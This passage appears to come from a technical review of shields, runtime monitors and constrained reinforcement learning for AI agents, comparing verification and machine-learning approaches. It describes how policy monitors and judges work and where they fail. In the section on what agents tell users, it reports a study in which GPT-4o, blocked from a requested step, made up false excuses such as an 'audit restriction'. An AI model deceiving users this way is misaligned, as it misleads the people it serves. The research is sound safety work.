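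In a live test, ShieldAgent checked each step and explained its objections to the agent. On the software site GitLab, the share of completed tasks that followed the policy rose from 23% to 51%, which was much better than with any other judge, but about half of the completed tasks still broke the policy. A newer model than GPT-4o would probably make fewer errors as the judge, but it still wouldn't guarantee that the agent follows the policy.

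*ProbGuard* (2025), originally called Pro2Guard, predicts violations instead of judging single actions. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts and learns from recorded runs how often one situation leads to another. This gives it a Markov chain, from which it can compute the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Suppose a household robot left the kitchen with the stove on in 100 recorded cases, and something later caught fire in 30 of them. ProbGuard would estimate the risk at 30% and could intervene before the robot leaves.

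In its developers' tests on household robots and self-driving cars, ProbGuard was able to improve safety while preserving task performance. It doesn't solve a game either. Its chain describes the agent and its environment together, so an update to the language model may make the estimates wrong. The estimates can also miss anything that never happened in the recorded runs, like the rise of 2 that was absent from the tank's model.

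### Rules that depend on meaning

A monitor can still guarantee a rule about the order of named tool calls when the agent is a language model, provided that every relevant action goes through the monitor. Many company rules are of this kind. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined existing tests for agents and found that exact checks can enforce 74% of the requirements in their policies, often by simple means. However, it also found that 85% of the tests had no concrete policy, only general goals or an appeal to common sense.

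The rule about customer data depends on both kinds of fact. The monitor can compare the recipient's address with a list of company addresses, and a manager can approve by pressing a button. But something has to read the email to tell whether it contains customer data. If a classifier does this and detects customer data in 90% of the emails that contain it, the automaton lets the other 10% through, however carefully the engineer built it.

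A rule that looks exact can still depend on a judgement about meaning. Some of the τ-bench rules require the customer's explicit consent. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records this consent, but the agent itself calls it. The solver can prove that the agent recorded consent before acting, but not that the customer gave it.

MENTOR depends in the same way on a second language model, the labeler, which turns the user's request and free-text results into facts that the game can use. Anand and colleagues tested how much the labeler's quality matters by counting the tasks in which an agent succeeded in all three attempts. In one domain, the small Qwen3 agent did so in 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeler, but in only 2% with the open model Qwen3.6. Without a shield, the agent had passed the stricter test of five successes in five attempts in 33% of tasks, so with bad labels, the shield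 was far worse than no shield. With a labeler of only 4 billion parameters, trained on GPT-4.1's answers, the agent reached 68%. In another domain, the choice of labeler made little difference.

The translation of the manual into formulas also affects the agent's success. In a third domain, the same agent with the same game solver succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of tasks when the formulas came from Claude Opus 5, and on 34% when they came from a weaker Claude model.

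An engineer can avoid some classifiers by tracking where data comes from. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system that records which tool results and messages each action depends on. A rule can then forbid external emails that depend on a customer record, whatever their wording. The rule also works when one agent reads the record and passes a summary to a second agent, whose history contains no lookup. But anything a language model has read may influence what it writes, so a cautious system may also block emails that contain no customer data.

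Teams of agents need such joint tracking. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, so agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* splits each policy clause into three parts, one of which covers where a record may travel, and uses a separate monitor for each part. In three simulated domains, the combined monitors stopped every attack with no observed false alarms and took microseconds per event. When only one or two of the monitors were used, a substantial share of the attacks succeeded.

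### How far the numbers can be trusted

Error rates from different papers are hard to compare. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that each enforcement system comes with its own benchmark and that most of the tests are about attacks. It proposes a minimal standard for comparison, a check based only on whether the task should change any data and whether the agent changed any. An enforcer that can't beat this check isn't worth using.

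The scoring programs can also be wrong. Anand and colleagues found that SOP-Bench, a test based on company procedures, doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-registration tasks, the agent has to look up a patient's insurance status and other details and enter them in a form. In 68% of the runs scored as successful, an unshielded Qwen3 agent made entries that didn't match what it had looked up. With MENTOR, this never happened in a successful run, but the official score doesn't measure the difference.

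### What the agent tells the user

All these enforcers check actions, and a monitor for tool calls doesn't control what the agent writes to the user. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies what a blocked agent says. In its experiments, GPT-4o played a bank employee, and a finite-state machine blocked the step the customer requested. Further instructions gradually ruled out honest ways to respond, such as dropping the role or referring to bank policy. The same three researchers also wrote *One Automaton to Rule Them All* (2026), about shields for AI agents.

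When honest answers were available, GPT-4o gave them and invented no technical excuses in 360 turns. Under the stricter instructions, it made up obstacles in 6 of 8 long conversations. It told customers of an "audit restriction" and a delayed hand-off between two computer systems, neither of which appeared in its instructions. The finite-state machine worked correctly throughout, since the agent never reached the forbidden step.

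These results come from one model, released in 2024, and its instructions had already permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at such excuses, so the excuses were less spontaneous than Rodríguez and colleagues suggest. The conflict could easily arise in practice, for instance when an agent must always help, may not open the account, and may not reveal why. Rodríguez and colleagues propose checking before each reply whether the agent can satisfy all its rules at once, and handing the conversation to a human if it can't. For rules about tool calls, a synthesis tool can do this check in advance by testing whether the specification is realizable. An instruction such as "be helpful" has no formula, so the engineer has to give the agent a way to refuse honestly.

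## Where the verification and machine learning communities have failed to connect

Machine learning researchers usually approach safe reinforcement learning without a shield. According to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, the prevalent formalism is the constrained MDP, which adds one or more costs to an ordinary MDP. The agent maximizes its expected return while keeping each expected total cost below a limit d:

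maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

For the water tank, the cost c could be 1 when the tank overflows and 0 otherwise. Constrained reinforcement learning and shielding have the same purpose and share much of their mathematics, but researchers in each field make little use of the other's work.

### What each side counts as a result

Verification researchers prove that a property holds in every run of a given model, and a single violation refutes the claim. Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning usually report average return and average cost in a simulator. A violation adds to the average cost, and the method succeeds if that average stays within a limit. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. They set the cost limit at 25 per episode, so a robot could break a rule in 25 of its 1,000 steps and still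 meet the limit.

Many of the algorithms turn the cost into a penalty λ and adjust it during training:

λ ← λ + α(C − d)

Here C is the measured cost and α is a small step size. The penalty grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks while the agent stays below it, so the designer no longer has to guess the right penalty. The risky valve setting described earlier earns 1 extra point per use and causes an overflow once in 200 uses. If the limit is one overflow per 1,000 decisions, the penalty should settle at 200, where both settings are worth the same. The best policy then picks the risky setting at random a fifth of the time. This agent causes as many overflows as the limit allows, and it has to cause some of them to find the right penalty.

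Discounting can weaken the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the cost. A policy certain to collide at that step therefore satisfies a limit of 0.01.

The two standards coincide when d, the limit on expected cost, is 0. In a finite MDP, the expected cost is zero only if no possible run contains a violation, and a policy achieves this exactly when it stays in the winning region of the safety game. The penalty method cannot reliably find such a policy, because the penalty never shrinks and grows only when the agent causes another violation. Kushwaha and colleagues list guaranteeing zero violations as an open research problem. A shield solves it when a sound model is available and the game has a solution, but their problem is harder because the agent starts without a model.

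The two communities' benchmarks also differ. A problem in SYNTCOMP, the synthesis competition, is a file of formulas with no reward, so a learning algorithm has nothing to maximize. A Gym-style environment, named after a common reinforcement learning interface, is a program that takes an action and returns an observation and a reward. Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, also returns a cost. Neither lists all possible transitions, so a synthesis algorithm has no model to read.

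| | Verification | Constrained reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | formulas and a complete model | a simulator that returns rewards and costs |
| Result | a proof for every run of the model | average return and cost over some runs |
| One violation | refutes the result | adds to the average |
| Typical conferences | CAV, TACAS | NeurIPS, ICML |

Separate conferences explain less of the gap than one might expect. Of the nine works on shields that Pranger and Könighofer cite, five appeared at conferences or in a journal for artificial intelligence and machine learning, only two at verification conferences, one at a joint conference, and one in a general computing magazine.

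A bigger obstacle is that the experiments rarely compare shields with constrained training methods. Pranger and Könighofer compared PPO agents with and without a shield, as did *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Neither tested an agent with a cost limit, so a machine learning researcher cannot tell from these experiments whether a shield is better than the usual method. Georgescu and colleagues included two methods that build the constraint into training, but their tests covered only two small tasks.

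### One idea under several names

Researchers in several fields have proposed a component that stops an unsafe action before it takes effect. Each field has its own name for it, and the names are not exact synonyms:

| Name | Where it is common | What is typical of it |
|---|---|---|
| supervisor | control of discrete events | disables some events and leaves the rest to the plant |
| runtime assurance, Simplex | aerospace and embedded systems | switches to a trusted backup controller |
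| shield | verification | follows from formulas and a model |
| justified speculative control | theorem proving | allows actions that a proof covers |
| safety filter, safety layer | control theory and robot learning | changes an action as little as necessary |
| action mask | reinforcement learning software | lists the allowed actions, whatever the reason |

An action mask does not by itself guarantee safety. A chess program can use one to exclude illegal moves, and a shield can use the same software to exclude dangerous ones. In one paper, Pranger and Könighofer describe a pre-shield that gives the learning algorithm an "action mask" and a post-shield that acts as a "safety filter". Kushwaha and colleagues show a safety filter between a learning agent and a car, and discuss shielding as a method of safe exploration. A search for only one of these terms will miss much of the relevant work.

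### Who cites whom

Reference lists give a rough measure of the gap. The table covers the lists in the paper by Kushwaha and colleagues, the survey of formal methods in robot learning by Manganaris and colleagues, and the review article on shields. Entries were counted by hand and assigned to topics by title, and repeated entries were counted separately.

| Review | References | On shields for learned agents | On constrained reinforcement learning |
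|---|---|---|---|
| Kushwaha and colleagues | 124 | 2 | main subject |
| Manganaris and colleagues | 263 | 0 | 4 |
| *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | 40 | main subject | 1 |

The two long surveys share only four references: Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs, a review of safe learning in robotics, a method based on Lyapunov functions, and a paper on safe apprenticeship learning. The last appeared at the verification conference CAV, but Kushwaha and colleagues cite it as a preprint. No title in their reference list mentions temporal logic or synthesis.

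The review of shields shares three references with the paper by Kushwaha and colleagues, including one about shields for several agents. The two references it shares with the paper by Manganaris and colleagues are a textbook on model checking and a 2015 *Nature* paper on deep Q-learning.

The zero for Manganaris and colleagues is the most surprising number, because their survey is about formal methods. They cite early work on reactive synthesis and discuss monitors that halt a policy so a person can intervene, but they do not cover shields as a method. Researchers who apply formal methods to robots can therefore overlook each other's work too, so the split is not simply between verification and machine learning.

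The next table shows which reference lists include particular works or ideas. It adds the tool paper by Pranger and Könighofer and the short paper by Mitsch, who works on theorem proving.

| Work or idea | Kushwaha and colleagues | Manganaris and colleagues | *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | Pranger and Könighofer | Mitsch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloem and colleagues' first shields (2015) | – | – | yes | yes | – |
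| Alshiekh and colleagues' shields for learning | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Fulton and Platzer's justified speculative control | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| Simplex | – | – | yes | – | yes |
| supervisory control | – | – | yes | – | – |
| safety layer (Dalal and colleagues, 2018) | yes | – | – | – | – |
| barrier functions in reinforcement learning | yes | yes | – | – | – |

The two long surveys cover barrier functions, which come from control theory, while the other three papers mostly cite work based on logic. No row in the table has a "yes" in every column.

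The second row also shows why such counts need caution. The review of shields credits a 2017 journal article on shield synthesis and does not cite Alshiekh and colleagues, although Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer co-wrote both the review and the uncited paper. A missing citation therefore does not prove that an author is unaware of a work, and a magazine article with 40 references has to leave a lot out. Five reference lists are also a small sample, chosen by topic rather than at random. They show that these papers draw on different literatures, but not how common this is or why it happens.

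### Shields outside the learning software

Pranger and Könighofer attribute much of the gap to software. Most reinforcement learning researchers work in Python, but to use a shield they had to write a model in the specialized language PRISM, run a program called Tempest from the command line, convert the resulting table, and write code to connect it to their learning software. As far as Pranger and Könighofer know, Tempest was the only available tool that computed shields for probabilistic environments. Established model checkers can find a good strategy but have no built-in way to export all the allowed actions.

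TempestPy (also called Tempestry in its paper), presented in June 2026, is a Python library that connects Tempest to the Gym-style interface. One command computes the risk of every action from a model and a safety property. Another wraps the environment so that the learning algorithm receives a mask at every step. Users can change the risk threshold without repeating the main computation.

The user still has to supply the model and a function that maps each observation to a state of that model. For a real tank, this function might receive a level of 37.4 litres, a water temperature and the time since the valve last moved. It would have to ignore the temperature, assign the level to an interval and determine whether the valve is locked. If it assigns the wrong interval, the shield uses the wrong row of its table, as it would after a perception error, and the proof does not cover the mistake.

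An accompanying library, MiniGridSafe, removes both tasks for simple grid worlds. Users can add slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat, and other agents that patrol or pursue. It then generates the PRISM model from the same definition as the learning environment, so the two match by construction.

TempestPy also calculates risk to the standard expected in verification. A common way to compute a risk is to start with an estimate of zero, update it repeatedly and stop when it barely changes. Suppose that in each step a robot crashes with probability one in ten million, reaches safety with the same probability, and otherwise stays where it is. Its risk of eventually crashing is 50%, but the first update changes the estimate by only one ten-millionth. A program that stops when changes fall below one millionth would report almost no risk. Pranger and Könighofer therefore added an algorithm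 with a sound stopping rule for games with chance, and TempestPy uses sound methods by default.

Poor software plausibly slowed the use of shields. By 2023, researchers in constrained reinforcement learning already had OmniSafe, a library of ready-made algorithms, and the Safety-Gymnasium tasks to test them on. But the claim comes from the developers of the new tool, who present no survey of researchers and no data on how many use the tool. They also say that building a faithful model remains a "formidable challenge". If that is the main obstacle, more convenient software will help mostly with tasks as simple as grid worlds.

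### The complaints on both sides

A common objection to shields is that the models they need do not exist. Manganaris and colleagues write that it is "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases" to assume that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully. They observe that robotics researchers increasingly prefer numerical methods that scale better, and they expect future work to accept weaker guarantees in return.

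Verification researchers can reply that reinforcement learning experiments already depend on models, because nearly all of them run in simulators. But these experiments usually lack a model that an algorithm can analyse completely. A simulator computes one next state at a time, whereas computing a shield requires all the possible next states. The difference is large for a robot with many joints and small for a grid world. Someone also has to define a constrained agent's cost function by deciding which states are unsafe, which is a large part of writing a safety specification.

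The other objection is that shields are too conservative, and verification researchers partly agree. Mitsch writes that existing shielding methods restrict learning to actions that engineers have already verified. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* concedes that a worst-case view may be too conservative and that a restrictive shield can keep the agent from exploring enough to find the best policy. In Heck and colleagues' corridor example, the shield that allowed no risk accepted only 2% of the agent's choices.

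If a shield seems too restrictive because its model contains moves that never happen, a more precise model will allow more actions. If the model is already precise, every blocked action could lead to a violation, and the dispute is about how much risk to accept. A probabilistic shield lets the designer choose that risk, but it needs reliable probabilities.

Verification researchers object that measuring safety does not guarantee it. Even the 1,000 failure-free runs per system in Shi and colleagues' tests are consistent with a failure rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 robots that each make one such run a day would have about 30 failures a day.

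Machine learning researchers can answer that a proof about a wrong model is no guarantee either, and that tests can reveal problems nobody thought to model. Kim and colleagues' robot, for example, sometimes hit obstacles that lay between its lidar beams, although its shield satisfied every rule. This is a strong argument for testing real systems but a weaker one for testing in a simulator. Simulator tests can miss the same things as a formal model, and they cover only some of the simulator's possible runs.

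### The verified AI agenda

*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, by Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, was one of the earliest broad attempts to connect verification and machine learning. It first circulated in 2016, and a version appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2022. It names five challenges: modelling the environment, writing specifications, modelling systems that learn, making the computations scale, and designing systems to be correct from the start.

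The work around this agenda produced usable software, including Scenic, a language for describing test scenes, and VerifAI, a toolkit that searches simulations for failures. Manganaris and colleagues describe a related method by Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia for self-driving cars that use a neural network to interpret camera images. The method first looks for perception errors that would make the controller break a rule, then checks whether the network makes them. This can find dangerous mistakes in systems too complex to verify, but finding none does not prove that the system is safe.

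The same three researchers had already helped connect the fields with a 2014 paper, written with two colleagues, that turned LTL formulas into rewards. Despite the flaw in its translation, Manganaris and colleagues credit it with starting a line of research, which has since reached robotic manipulation and locomotion. This idea may have spread more easily than shields because rewards fit the Gym-style interface and do not require a model.

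Of the five reference lists above, only the one in the review of shields includes the verified AI agenda. Kushwaha and colleagues cite Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, but for a different paper, on how self-driving cars can influence human drivers.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group included Yoshua Bengio from machine learning and Clark Barrett and Seshia from verification. They argued that a safe AI system needs three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

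A shield for the tank has the same components on a tiny scale. The proposal extends them to much more capable systems and to harms that are hard to define. It is a framework and research agenda, so it did not produce a verified system of that kind.

Andrew Dickson criticized this type of programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof is about symbols, so its value for the physical world depends on how accurately the symbols describe that world. For many of the most serious threats, nobody has an accurate enough model or can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. For example, a proof that a new molecule is harmless would need a detailed model of the human body.

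Dalrymple and colleagues' framework allows a verifier to prove a limit on the probability of harm, and a world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. The framework therefore does not require perfect prediction, but someone still has to justify the uncertainty estimates. An engineer can do that for a tank with known pipes by measuring the inflow, but nobody has shown how to do it for an AI system that acts on a whole society.

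### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded work based on similar ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, which was first led by Dalrymple and began with a thesis published in early 2024. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could deliver economic benefits in business- and safety-critical fields. Technical Area 1 was to develop the mathematical tools, and Technical Area 2 was to connect them to machine learning. In June 2025, ARIA was looking for a single team to lead the second phase of Technical Area 2, with a budget of £18 million (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025).

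ARIA later cancelled Technical Area 2 of *Safeguarded AI* "as part of a strategic pivot", according to its funding page. The agency moved its effort to Technical Area 1 and expanded that area's scope.

In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) gave some of the reasons. AI now lets more people carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and many power grids, water systems and air traffic control systems use the internet. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that formal verification can make software meaningfully secure, and AI might make it faster and cheaper. ARIA also expected AI to change society sooner than it had assumed, and it wanted results in a field where feedback comes quickly.

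The programme continues in 2026 under Nora Ammann. On its *Safeguarded AI* overview page, ARIA announces a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and plans to turn the programme's tools into open infrastructure. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed the programme's funding as open in September 2026.

The cancelled part of the programme would have used verification to make AI systems safe, whereas the new plan uses AI to help engineers verify software. ARIA gave urgency and speed as its reasons for the change, so the cancellation is not evidence that the original idea cannot work. However, a large public programme has dropped the part meant to bring machine learning and verification together.

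### Joint meetings and shared problems

Smaller efforts have continued at conferences. A 2022 symposium on formal methods included a track called "Formal methods meet machine learning". The 2023 proceedings of a newer conference series, "Bridging the Gap between AI and Reality", include Brorholt and colleagues' shield for the bouncing ball. In 2025, Learning for Dynamics and Control, a conference that brings together machine learning and control theory, published a method for predicting violations in systems whose inner workings are unknown.

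These meetings have produced useful papers, but shield researchers still lack a common competition like VNN-COMP, where different tools are run on the same neural networks. MiniGridSafe could supply suitable problems because each task exists both as a learning environment and as a formal model. A constrained agent could train in the environment while a synthesis tool computed a shield from the model, and both could be evaluated with the same tests. The first published experiments with MiniGridSafe only compare agents that have a shield with agents that don't.
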